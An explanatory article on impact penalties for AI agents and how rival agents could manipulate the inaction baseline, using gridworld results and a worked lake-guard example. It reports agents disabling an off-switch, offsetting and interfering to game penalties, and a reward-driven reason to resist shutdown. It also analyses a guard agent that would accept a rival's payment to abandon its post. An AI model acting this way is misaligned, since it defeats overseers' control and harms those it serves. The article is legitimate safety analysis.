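# How other agents can manipulate the "do nothing" baseline of an impact-limited AI

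## Impact penalties and the baselines they use

An impact-limited agent is an AI agent whose objective combines a reward for doing its task with a penalty for changing the world in the process. The agent calculates the penalty by comparing the actual world with a baseline. Designers usually choose as the baseline the world in which the agent does nothing. AI safety researchers have worked on impact penalties since the mid-2010s, mostly to stop capable systems from damaging things their designers forgot to mention.

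The comparison gets harder when other agents are present, because what happens if the agent does nothing depends on how the others would behave in that case. A rival who understands the penalty can exploit this by shifting the baseline or by arranging things so that any useful response counts as a big change. Very little published work deals with this problem directly. Research on impact penalties grew out of worry about accidents caused by the agent itself, and its best-known test environments contain nobody with a reason to exploit the penalty.

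### Why designers proposed penalising impact

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) begins with goals that sound harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering spam or curing one person's cancer. A weak system will pursue these roughly as its makers intend. A very powerful one might filter the spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient. The standard fix is to add safety clauses to the goal, but the system needs more of them as it gains power. Armstrong and Levinstein instead wanted a general limit on impact, so that the system would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world roughly as it was, even if its goal was dangerous.

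Impact penalties are appealing because "change little" may be easier to specify than "do no harm". According to Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, a list of forbidden effects depends on human values throughout and will miss effects the system only later becomes able to cause. A general tendency to have few side effects, by contrast, might have a simple core that a system could learn from a manageable amount of training. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) also argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes can serve as a rough substitute for all the preferences nobody wrote down.

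Such a penalty may not be able to stay fully neutral about values. Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher behind much of the work, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a measure of impact which is both useful and free of human preferences is probably impossible. One example discussed was a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if the water is ordinary, but the spill may matter a good deal if the water is special in some way. The robot cannot know whether the spill matters without knowing something about what people want.

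### The formula

Lindner and colleagues give a general form that covers most proposals in the literature:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the actual world state and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d converts the difference between them into a number, and the penalty weight λ sets how heavily that number counts against the task. The agent receives this total at every time step. Armstrong and Levinstein had used the same structure with other letters. They also wanted to cap the task reward but not the penalty, so that no amount of success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

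An outright ban on irreversible changes is too strict for many ordinary tasks. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare two examples. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a slightly longer route, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs, so a ban would stop it from starting. With a sensible λ, a penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the value of the finished omelette.

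Designers mostly find a sensible λ by trial and error. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty in each of their test worlds and kept the value that led to the best behaviour. This approach works when the designer can score the outcome and start again.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Every change since then counts as deviation, including the movement of a clock's hands. The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a similar baseline, the world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, so the comparison restarts at every step. "Doing nothing" means taking a no-op, an action with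 the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step.

Suppose an agent moved a chair an hour ago and is now standing still. Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty counts both the moved chair and the movement of the wall clock's hands. Under the initial inaction baseline, it counts only the chair, since the hands would have moved anyway. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty is currently zero, because doing nothing a moment ago would have left the chair where it is now.

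Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced the stepwise baseline in *Conservative Agency*, partly to allow for the response of other agents in the environment, such as humans. They give this reason in a single sentence and did not test it against any agent that responds.

### Two ways to measure deviation

The crudest deviation measure, unreachability, is how hard it would be for the agent to get from the actual state back to the baseline state. If the agent can't get back, the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no additional penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

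Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability to fix this. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. If the trip takes N steps it equals γ to the power N, where γ is a discount factor at or just below 1. (In a world with chance in it, R is the expected value of that quantity under the best available policy, a policy being a rule that says what the agent does in each situation.) The deviation is then

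d(s, b) = (1/n) · Σ max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

where the sum runs over all n states x that the world can be in. For each possible state, the formula asks how much harder it has become to reach than it would have been from the baseline, and then it averages the losses. The "max" throws away any gains. Take a made-up world of ten states, all of them reachable from the baseline, four of which contain an intact vase. An agent that breaks the vase loses four of the ten and, without discounting, has a deviation of 0.4.

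Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the measure of Turner and colleagues. It replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each function i, let Q(i, a) be the most reward the agent could go on to collect under that function if it takes action a now. The penalty for action a is

Σ | Q(i, a) − Q(i, no-op) |

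which the agent divides by a scaling term, such as the sum of the Q(i, no-op) values, and multiplies by λ. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so AUP charges for gains in ability as well as for losses. The auxiliary functions can even be random. Turner and colleagues normally used thirty, and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

Penalizing an agent for becoming more capable is meant to discourage it from avoiding shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, an agent that prevents this keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize that. In the test world that Turner and colleagues built for this case, agents under relative reachability and under a losses-only variant of AUP disabled the off-switch, whereas the full AUP agent left it alone, provided it could plan several steps ahead.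 But penalizing gains also penalizes any agent whose job is to protect something, since successful protection leaves it with more than it would have had by doing nothing.

### Interference and offsetting in the gridworlds

Much of the early evidence on baselines comes from two small grid worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used in their 2018 work. In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a human eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and can get there just as fast whether or not it pushes the dish off the belt. Pushing the dish off is interference, in which the agent stops someone else's change because that change would count as deviation from the baseline.

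In the vase world, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off the belt before it reaches the end and breaks. The fault to watch for is offsetting, where the agent takes the vase off, collects the points, and then puts it back to break, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing.

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | Interference under relative reachability and AUP | No offsetting |
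| Initial inaction | No interference | Offsetting under most deviation measures |
| Stepwise inaction | No interference | No offsetting |

The sushi result follows from the definitions. At the start nobody has eaten the dish, so the starting-state baseline counts an eaten dish as a deviation, and the agent can avoid the penalty by stopping the human from eating. In both inaction baselines the human eats the dish anyway, so eating it is not a deviation. On a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designer wants and 0 is the faulty behaviour, relative reachability and AUP with the starting-state baseline scored 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8, so a penalty with a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. Unreachability was the exception because the agent can never return to the exact starting state in that world, so the penalty was always at its maximum and did not affect the agent's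 behaviour.

Offsetting was less uniform. Of the eight penalties that the team tried with the initial inaction baseline, five produced it, one produced it some of the time, and two, which count only irreversible losses, avoided it. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so under those two the agent incurred no penalty for the rescue and had no reason to put the vase back. Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern in their tests. With the starting-state baseline, AUP led the agent to block a pallet on its way to a human, and with the initial inaction baseline the agent rescued a vase and put it back. With the stepwise baseline, the agent neither blocked the pallet nor put the vase back.

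*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the DeepMind group, defines when a penalty or bonus creates an incentive to interfere. With the task reward set to zero, the incentive exists if some other policy scores higher than doing nothing. The paper's own method rewards the agent for staying able to carry out possible later tasks. Without a baseline, that agent took the sushi once per episode on average. With a baseline, which removes from the bonus any tasks that would have become impossible anyway, it never did. A neural-network approximation interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. The paper also proves that the corrected method never rewards interference, but the proof covers only deterministic worlds. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a human walks in and knocks over the vase,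 the agent should compare itself with what this human was going to do today, and averaging over all the possible humans gives the wrong answer. The researchers could handle this in a simulator by fixing the random seed, but there is no obvious way to do the same outside one.

All of these experiments date from 2018 to 2020, which is old by the standards of current AI, and they used small learners in small worlds. The other agents in them followed scripts. For example, the human at the end of the belt eats whatever arrives, and another human paces back and forth along a line. None of them knows about the agent's penalty or can gain from it. The results are good evidence about how a penalty affects the agent's own conduct, but they provide no evidence about how a baseline fares against someone who wants to exploit it.

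### Delayed effects and the open door

The stepwise baseline looked best in those tests, but on its own it misses delayed harm. Designers can account for such harm with inaction rollouts, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. By comparing the rollout from the actual state with the rollout from the baseline state, they can penalize an action immediately for its later effects, such as a vase breaking two steps after the agent puts it on a belt.

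In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues showed that this repair is incomplete. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then shuts the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to close the door. Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, but one that everyone would want.

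They therefore went back to recommending the initial inaction baseline, and suggested using the task reward to prevent the bad kind of offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for every moment the vase stays whole. Lindner and colleagues found this unsatisfying. A reward big enough to prevent offsetting may also be big enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks have no clear end state to reward. An agent that keeps receiving reward after the job is done also has a reason to resist shutdown. They called offsetting an unsolved problem and asked for a new baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that the initial inaction baseline becomes more dangerous over time, because other people make plans around what the agent has done, so undoing an old change can hurt them badly. Krakovna said on AXRP that she no longer thought the stepwise baseline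 was a good idea and did not know what the right choice was.

Doing nothing is also a poor default for some jobs. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing, so under a stepwise penalty, an agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee on the seats while driving, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Where the idea stands in 2026

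Recent papers tend to borrow parts of the idea for other purposes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP but compare an overseeing group's scores for a proposed action with its scores for a cautious default, and adjust λ as mistakes occur. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a formula of the same form, the outcome minus a weighted harm rate, with harm measured relative to a reference action. One of its motivating cases is surgery that leaves early-stage patients worse off than a gentler treatment would have.

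Some of this work concerns language-model agents. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do favours for one another, including trap favours that can harm an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm among the traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same margin. The penalty targets harm to a particular party, so it tests the trade-off between caution and usefulness but not the choice of baseline. Two papers on agents that call software tools, *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) and *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026), cite the gridworld research as background. The latter extends the term "side effect" to cases where reading something prevents a change the agent will need to make later.

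In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use the baseline to grade outcomes, without any penalty. They take the value of the world with no agent deployed as the line between beneficial and detrimental results, and build a scale of catastrophe below it. By their account, side-effects researchers used the baseline to constrain an agent's behaviour.

### A lake, a guard and a rival

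Suppose an agent guards a town's lake, which holds 100 units of water, and a rival with a pump wants the water. Each unit that the agent saves from the rival is worth w = 2 to the agent, and the penalty weight is λ = 1 per unit of change. Each unit of water above or below the baseline level counts as one unit of change, and changes to other things, such as a pipe or a fence, are converted into the same units. The agent receives both the reward and the penalty once, at the end of the day.

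Suppose first that the pump runs on a timer and will take 30 units unless the agent closes a valve, and that closing the valve changes nothing else. Under the initial inaction baseline, the lake would end the day at 70. If the agent closes the valve, the lake stays at 100. The agent gets a reward of 2 × 30 = 60 for the water and a penalty of 1 × 30 = 30 for the deviation, for a net score of 30. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent closes the valve. Each unit saved adds w − λ = 1 to the score, and the agent will defend the lake as long as w is larger than λ. With λ = 3, closing the valve would score −30, so the agent would leave it open and the rival would get the water. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the same figures here if the agent uses a rollout to the end of the day, because closing the valve is a single action.

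The starting-state baseline is 100, so the agent now receives a penalty of 30 for doing nothing, while closing the valve earns 60 with no penalty. As in the sushi problem, the agent would close the valve even if the water were worth nothing to it, and even if the farmer had every right to pump.

Offsetting appears if the reward and penalty are timed differently. Suppose the agent receives its reward of 60 when it closes the valve, but is penalized every hour that the lake stands above the baseline. Under the initial inaction baseline, the penalty is 30 an hour from the time when the pump would have finished. Two hours of this cancel the whole reward, so the agent does better to collect its 60 and then drain 30 units from the lake.

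The penalty also depends on how deviation from the baseline is measured. Counting every unit above or below the baseline resembles AUP, since it penalizes the agent for water that stays in the lake just as it would for water the agent spilled. Under relative reachability, an agent that can reopen the valve would incur no penalty for keeping the lake full, because doing so closes off no options.

In all of these calculations, a timer set the figure of 30. A rival that knows w and λ can instead choose how much it would take if the agent did nothing.

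## What "if the agent did nothing" means when others respond

When a timer ran the pump, "if the agent did nothing" described a single world, in which the lake ended the day at 70. When a human rival runs the pump, the phrase is ambiguous, because the rival may behave differently depending on whether the agent is present and what they have heard about it. Calculating a penalty therefore requires deciding what the rival sees and knows in the imaginary world. Most papers usually leave this open when they define the baseline. Marklund and colleagues, summarising the side-effects literature in 2026, described the baseline as often being a scenario in which the agent takes no action.

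### Four readings

Suppose the agent now protects the lake by standing guard beside it, and leaves its post when it is inactive. On a day when the agent is on guard, the rival takes 10 units, which leaves 90. The rival has given its pump crew a standing order to take 40 units if they see no guard. If the rival knew in advance that the agent would be inactive, it would bring extra pumps and take 60.

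Under the new-policies reading, the others learn that the agent will be inactive and choose new policies in response. The rival takes 60 units, so the baseline is a lake with 40 units left. The actual lake has 90, so the agent has an impact of 50 just by standing guard.

Under the fixed-policies reading, the others keep their existing policies but still respond to what they observe. The crew sees no guard and follows the standing order, so the baseline is 60 units and standing guard has an impact of 30.

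Under the fixed-actions reading, the other agents do what they did in reality. The rival took 10 units today, so it also takes 10 in the baseline. The baseline is therefore 90 units, the same as in reality, and standing guard counts as having no impact.

Under the never-switched-on reading, the baseline is what would have happened if nobody had ever put the agent into service. This could be any of the figures above, depending on what the town did instead. The rival would take 60 if everyone knew that the town had no guard, but 10 if the town had hired an equally good human watchman.

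Lindner and colleagues point out in a footnote that never deploying an agent differs slightly from deploying one that does nothing, because the agent's presence can influence its surroundings. For a guard, the difference could be large. A crashed robot still standing by the water looks like a guard, so the pump crew would take 10 units. They would take 40 if someone wheeled the robot away.

The standard notation implies the fixed-policies reading. Lindner and colleagues write the initial inaction baseline as T(sₜ | s₀, π_inaction), the distribution of states at time t if the world begins in state s₀ and the agent follows a policy of doing nothing. T describes how everything except the agent behaves, including other people, so replacing the agent's policy doesn't change the rules by which they react. This seems to be a by-product of notation built for one agent and its surroundings rather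 than a considered view about rivals. It made little difference in the gridworlds because their scripted humans could not have chosen new policies.

### Interventions before and after people choose their policies

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gives a precise version of the distinction between new policies and fixed policies. It combines causal diagrams with game theory to study interventions, which are changes that someone outside a game makes to part of it. Players know about a pre-policy intervention before they choose their policies, so they can adapt to it. A post-policy intervention happens after they have chosen, and they cannot change their policies even if those policies no longer make sense.

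For a pre-policy intervention, the analyst changes the game and then works out how people would play the changed game. For a post-policy intervention, the analyst works out how people would play the original game and then changes the result. If the intervention is "the agent does nothing", the pre-policy version gives the new-policies reading and the post-policy version gives the fixed-policies reading.

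The main example is a model of the job market. A worker, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated hiring system can see only whether the worker went. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. Suppose someone forces the worker to go without the firm knowing. The worker's expected payoff can then be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two sides had reached. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which neither side would gain by changing its own policy alone. In some equilibria no worker chooses university, which allows the system to have a policy of rejecting graduates.

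If the firm knows that the worker has to go to university, it learns nothing from a degree. Under the example's payoffs, the firm then does better by hiring everyone than by hiring no one, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 whatever the earlier equilibrium was. Hammond and colleagues illustrate the pre-policy case with a different change, a lottery that sends half of all workers to university. The firm hires everyone in that case too, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

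A game can have several equilibria, which complicates impact penalties. The framework then answers a question about an intervention with a set of values, but a penalty needs one number. Under the new-policies reading, the agent would have to predict which equilibrium everyone would settle into after hearing that it was off, and two competent forecasters could disagree about that without either making a mistake.

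Hammond and colleagues also stress that the distinction depends on what people know when they decide, not on the order of moves in the game. The pump crew acts after the guard has gone, but it is only carrying out an order that the rival wrote before knowing about any absence. The rival is therefore not adapting to the guard's absence, and the intervention is still post-policy.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) explains the same point with a mouse that starts each trial in the middle of three squares, with cheese usually on the right. If experimenters change all the trials so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse can learn to go left, but if they move the cheese in a single trial after the mouse has finished learning, it goes right as usual. Similarly, a rival would soon notice that a guard was off every Sunday and would bring extra pumps on Sundays, but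 a single unexplained absence would trigger only the standing order.

Kenton and colleagues also show that the answer can depend on where we draw the boundary around an agent. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change. They think the same is true of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which would change their policies only if someone retrained them. So if the rival's pump runs on a trained controller, the new-policies and fixed-policies readings give the same result for the controller but may give different results for the company that trains it.

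### Fixed policies and fixed actions

Standing guard affects the water only by changing the rival's decision, from taking 40 units to taking 10, so it has no impact under the fixed-actions reading. Closing a valve against a timer-driven pump, by contrast, has a purely physical effect, so the baseline is 70 under every reading.

Most real actions lie between these. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) split an action's effect into the part that comes through agents' later actions and the part that comes through the physical state. One of their test environments simulates sepsis care, where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override it. In one case where treatment failed, they estimated that it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. How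 the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards accounted for 45.6% of this effect, and the change in the patient's condition for the rest.

In their total effect, every agent keeps reacting under its existing policy, as in the fixed-policies reading. They also define an effect that holds all later actions at what the agents actually did, as in the fixed-actions reading. Subtracting the part that runs through the agents from the total effect does not always give this second effect, because what the agents do can interact with the state in which they do it.

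*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, suggests that effects through other agents are often large. It examines simulated sepsis cases that ended badly and searches for alternative actions that would probably have saved the patient. At one fairly high level of trust between clinician and AI, close to 40% of the AI's alternatives with a total effect above 0.8 (where 1 means certain success) also had an effect above 0.75 through the clinician alone. A recommendation could therefore look excellent because it would have changed what the clinician did, even if the recommended treatment was no better. The clinician and the AI were on the same side in these simulations, so the figures don't measure what a rival could achieve, but they do suggest that freezing other people's actions can leave out much of an action's effect.

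Freezing the other agents' actions is still useful for some purposes, such as training agents to cooperate. *MAGIC* (2026), one such training method, replaces one agent's action with alternatives while keeping the situation and the teammates' current actions the same. It then predicts how the teammates' futures would differ, to isolate what the one agent contributed. An impact penalty built the same way would not count harm that an agent causes by prompting someone else to do it.

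### How the reading changes the agent's best choice

The same agent can also act differently under different readings. Suppose the town gives the agent a flat 40 points for a day on guard, instead of rewarding it for each unit saved, and λ is still 1. The agent can stand guard, leave without telling anyone, or tell the rival in advance and then leave. Its score is the points it earns minus the difference between the actual lake and the baseline.

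| What the agent does | Water left | New policies (baseline 40) | Fixed policies (baseline 60) | Fixed actions (baseline moves with the rival) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands guard | 90 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 40 − 0 = 40 |
| Leaves quietly | 60 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Tells the rival and leaves | 40 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 20 = −20 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

With the new-policies baseline, the agent does best by telling the rival that it is leaving. The baseline is a world in which the rival knows the agent is off, so telling the rival makes the real world match it. If the agent leaves quietly, it incurs a penalty of 20 even though it has done nothing, because the rival doesn't find out and takes less water than in the baseline.

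Under the fixed-actions baseline, the agent stays at its post, but only because it is rewarded for staying. The baseline doesn't penalize the tip-off. If the rival offered the agent 50 points to announce its absence and walk away, the agent would accept, and the town would lose 50 units of water with no measured impact.

The fixed-policies baseline does better on both counts, because it penalizes an agent for bringing about harm through someone else but not for doing nothing. This is a good reason to prefer it as a starting point, even if researchers arrived at it by accident.

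### When only some people find out

Some people may know that an agent is off while others don't. In the earlier framework, Hammond and colleagues assumed that either every player could see an intervention before choosing a policy or none could. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends that framework to let each player see a different subset of the interventions, with the original two categories as special cases.

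The method arranges the changes in stages, so that each player's view matches the game at one stage. The analyst solves the game at the first stage, fixes the policies of the players who will learn nothing more, makes the next changes, and solves the game again for the remaining players.

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates partial knowledge. Two prisoners each serve one year if both stay silent and two years if both betray each other. If only one betrays, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five years. Suppose a designer changes the rules so that both go free if both stay silent, but tells only one of them. The informed prisoner sees staying silent as a reasonable choice, while the other still expects both to betray. If the informed prisoner chooses at random and the other betrays, the pair's expected total is 4.5 years, compared with 4 when both betray under the old rules. The reward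 for cooperation has made the pair worse off, and the same happens if the designer only pretends to change the rules.

Similarly, suppose two rivals at the lake each own one pump, and each would take half of the amounts given earlier: 5 units if a guard were present, 20 if they saw no guard, and 30 if they knew in advance that the agent was off. If only one has an informant in the town hall, that rival would take 30 units and the other 20, making the baseline 50. Standing guard then has an impact of 40, between the figures for fixed policies and new policies. To calculate its penalty, the agent would need to know who has informants.

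### Armstrong and Levinstein's failed signal

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a way to make the never-switched-on reading precise. The AI would start only if a signal gets through a wire that passes through a noisy medium, such as an unstable gas. There is a tiny chance that the gas blocks the signal and the AI stays off, and the baseline is the world given that this happened. The chance of failure must be above zero for the comparison to make sense, but it can be as small as the designers like, because a probability conditional on an event does not depend on how likely the event was.

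This is in effect a post-policy intervention implemented in hardware. Everybody chooses their policies expecting the AI to be on, and then the gas blocks the signal. Because nobody has any warning, the calculation leaves out the 60 units that the rival would have taken with advance knowledge. It also helps that the failure is random. If the AI were off because the town had run out of money, its absence would also be a sign of other problems, such as a broken fence, and the comparison would mix their effects with the AI's.

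Armstrong and Levinstein added a box that hides whether the AI is active, so that any visible difference comes from what it decides to do, not from its mere existence. Most proposals to put an AI in a box are instead meant to stop it from acting on the outside world. Hiding the AI's activity deals with the problem in Lindner and colleagues' footnote, as long as the AI can do its work out of sight.

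A guard deters people by being seen, so its absence is visible too. If the signal fails, the crew sees an empty bank and takes 40 units under the standing order, so standing guard has an impact of 30. The failed signal removes the rival's anticipation, but the rival still reacts to inaction it can see.

Armstrong and Levinstein recognised a broader version of this difficulty. People might report and discuss the fact that an AI had done something, which could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. If so, there may be no value of λ at which the AI does something useful with a small impact, so it would either do nothing or have a large impact.

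They suggest putting a stand-in in the box, such as a person, a chatbot or a less capable AI, which would produce a message if the main AI stayed off. A sensible message from the box would then no longer reveal that the AI was on. At the lake, the stand-in would be a watchman who takes over whenever the signal fails. The rival sees a guard either way and takes 10 units, so standing guard has no impact. Marklund and colleagues mention a related idea from Kosoy (2021), in which an agent can hand any decision to a human and the reference point is how well things would go if it always did. The drawback of a stand-in is that the AI would minimize its penalty by imitating it perfectly, which defeats the purpose of building a better AI. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by exempting a chosen result, such as a successful investment, from the comparison.

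They also describe a case in which designers stipulate what another agent does in the baseline. Two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth, each supplying one of the two coordinates. Each counts its impact only in worlds where the other is off, and in those worlds the laser misses anyway. Together they deflect the asteroid, yet neither has a large impact by its own measure. The arrangement fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other, since each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work. The designers wanted this large effect, but the same stipulation would also hide an unwanted one.

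### If people try again

In a footnote, Armstrong and Levinstein raise a further problem with the failed signal. If the signal failed, people would probably doubt their estimate of how rare a failure was, and would likely try to switch the AI on again. The baseline would then contain a working AI after a short delay. The guard would be back at the lake within the hour, and its measured impact would be the difference between starting at nine o'clock and starting at ten. Any harm the AI was going to do would appear in both worlds and count for very little.

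The footnote refers to a LessWrong post, *humans get different counterfactuals*, which proposes a second point of failure. The signal first passes through a stage that blocks it one time in a hundred, and then through the stage with the tiny failure probability ε. The AI can tell which stage blocked the signal, but people cannot. The AI still defines its baseline by the rare failure, but anyone who saw it fail to start would put the probability of the common failure at about 1 − 100ε. If ε is one in a million, that is 99.99%, so they would have no reason to panic about their models of the world. Because the common failure is likely enough to plan for, they could also arrange insurance or commit in advance not to try again immediately.

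This repair works well if everyone affected is friendly, but a rival can also plan for a one-in-a-hundred event. A rival who would hardly bother to write a standing order for a one-in-a-million failure has good reason to write one for a guard that fails to turn up three or four days a year. The repair makes the baseline more realistic by giving people time to think about the agent's absence, but some of them may use that time to work out how to exploit it.

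### Why a conditional commitment survives

A rival's actions can vary even when its policy is held fixed, because a policy also covers situations that have not come up. The rival's policy includes taking the 40 units even on days when it takes only 10, and the fixed-policies baseline uses the figure from that unused part of the policy.

If the order is to take X units when no guard is present, the baseline is 100 − X and the impact of standing guard is X − 10. The rival can raise the agent's measured impact from 30 to 70 by changing the order from 40 units to 80. The agent behaves as before, and the rival takes the same amount of water as long as the guard stays at its post. The failed signal does not prevent this, because the order was in place before the signal failed.

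The new-policies reading removes empty threats from the baseline only if the rival is free to reconsider. Such a rival would drop an order it did not want to carry out once it heard that the agent was off. But a rival that has made a commitment, which is a policy that it has bound itself to follow and that others can see, cannot choose a new policy, whatever it learns. If it has bound itself to take 80 units, the baseline is 20 under both readings.

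A rival can also commit to an action it would otherwise never choose. Mishra and colleagues represent a commitment as an intervention that fixes one player's policy before the others choose theirs. In their example, the leading player has one action that is better for it whatever the other player does, which gives it a payoff of 2. If the leader commits to the worse action instead, the other player responds differently and the leader gets 3. Similarly, a rival that can store only 60 units might commit to pumping out 80 and letting the excess drain away.

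Designers can settle the agent's side of the baseline in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about insuring against the side effects of AI agents, specifies the no-op in the insurance contract. The agent's operator therefore can't see the charge first and then pick whichever default action makes the side effects look smallest. This prevents one kind of manipulation, but the town has no similar contract that fixes what the rival would have done.

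An agent that is always on guard also can't learn by watching what the rival would do without a guard, since it never sees that happen. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) note that several causal models can fit the same record of behaviour but imply different things about what would have happened otherwise, so the analyst has to add assumptions. The town could instead withdraw the guard without warning on a few days and measure the lake. It would lose 30 units of water in each test, and if it tested often enough for the rival to spot a pattern, the rival would start to plan for the tests. The town would then be measuring the rival's new policies instead of its old ones. Without such tests, the agent's main evidence about the standing order may be the rival's own announcement of it. The agent calculates the baseline from its beliefs, so a bluff it believes raises the penalty as much as a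 real order would.

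## What counts as manipulating a baseline

A rival manipulates a baseline when it chooses its conduct partly because of how that conduct changes the agent's measured impact, and gains from the agent's changed behaviour. This definition is a new proposal, because the literature on impact penalties has no settled one. It includes the rival's reasons because ordinary conduct can also increase measured impact. A rival that raises its standing order from 40 units to 80 increases the agent's measured impact, but so does a neighbour who replaces a broken pump with a bigger one.

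### The rival moves first

In what economists call a Stackelberg game, one side commits openly and the other then responds. *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games* (Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, in which one firm, the leader, announces how much it will sell and cannot take this back. A second firm, the follower, then chooses the quantity that is its best response to the leader's choice.

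At the lake, the rival leads. It commits to a policy σ, such as a standing order for its pump crew, and that policy determines the baseline b(σ). The agent then takes the action a that maximises

task reward(a) − λ · d(s(a, σ), b(σ))

where s(a, σ) is the state of the world that results. The rival works out in advance what the agent would do under each policy, and commits to the one that leaves it best off after paying for the commitment.

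Suppose again that the town gives the agent a flat 40 points for a day on guard, that λ = 1, and that the baseline follows the fixed-policies reading. The rival's ordinary pumps can take 40 units without a guard. Extra pumps raise this to 60, but the rival gives up the equivalent of 5 units a day to keep them ready.

| Standing order | Baseline | Score for standing guard | Score for leaving | What the agent does | Rival's net gain |
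|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 60 | 40 − 30 = 10 | 0 | Stays | 10 |
| 60 units | 40 | 40 − 50 = −10 | 0 | Leaves | 60 − 5 = 55 |

The extra pumps would be useless if the guard stayed. They pay for themselves because hiring them makes the guard leave.

Security planners normally use this model with the defender, not the attacker, as the leader. Bošanský and colleagues mention software that schedules patrols at airports and ports in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. The defender commits to a schedule, and the attacker studies it and responds. An impact-limited guard gives up the lead because its decision depends on a baseline that the attacker helps to set. Its designers still move first when they choose λ, but this helps them only if they account for the attacker's response.

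Which side leads can also depend on who adapts faster. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies organisations that make decisions by formula and people who adapt their behaviour to it. If the organisation updates much faster than the people do, the people become the leaders. The paper's example is ride-hailing drivers who log off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to respond to the shortage, and return when fares have risen. An agent that recalculates its baseline every morning is in the pricing algorithm's position if its rival revises its orders once a month. Following isn't always a disadvantage, and Zrnic and colleagues found that both sides preferred the people to lead in one common type of prediction model. At the lake, though, the town loses every unit the rival gains.

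### Testing the rival's reasons

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test of intention that can make "partly because" exact. Someone who waters her plants intends them to grow, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. People often have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. A donor may want to help others, look generous and get a tax deduction, and would keep the money if only one of these were on offer. In such cases, the agent intends a set of outcomes if guaranteeing all of them would make the alternative action just as good, and none could be left out. The donor intends everything in that set, but not side effects of the donation such as the charity's newsletter.

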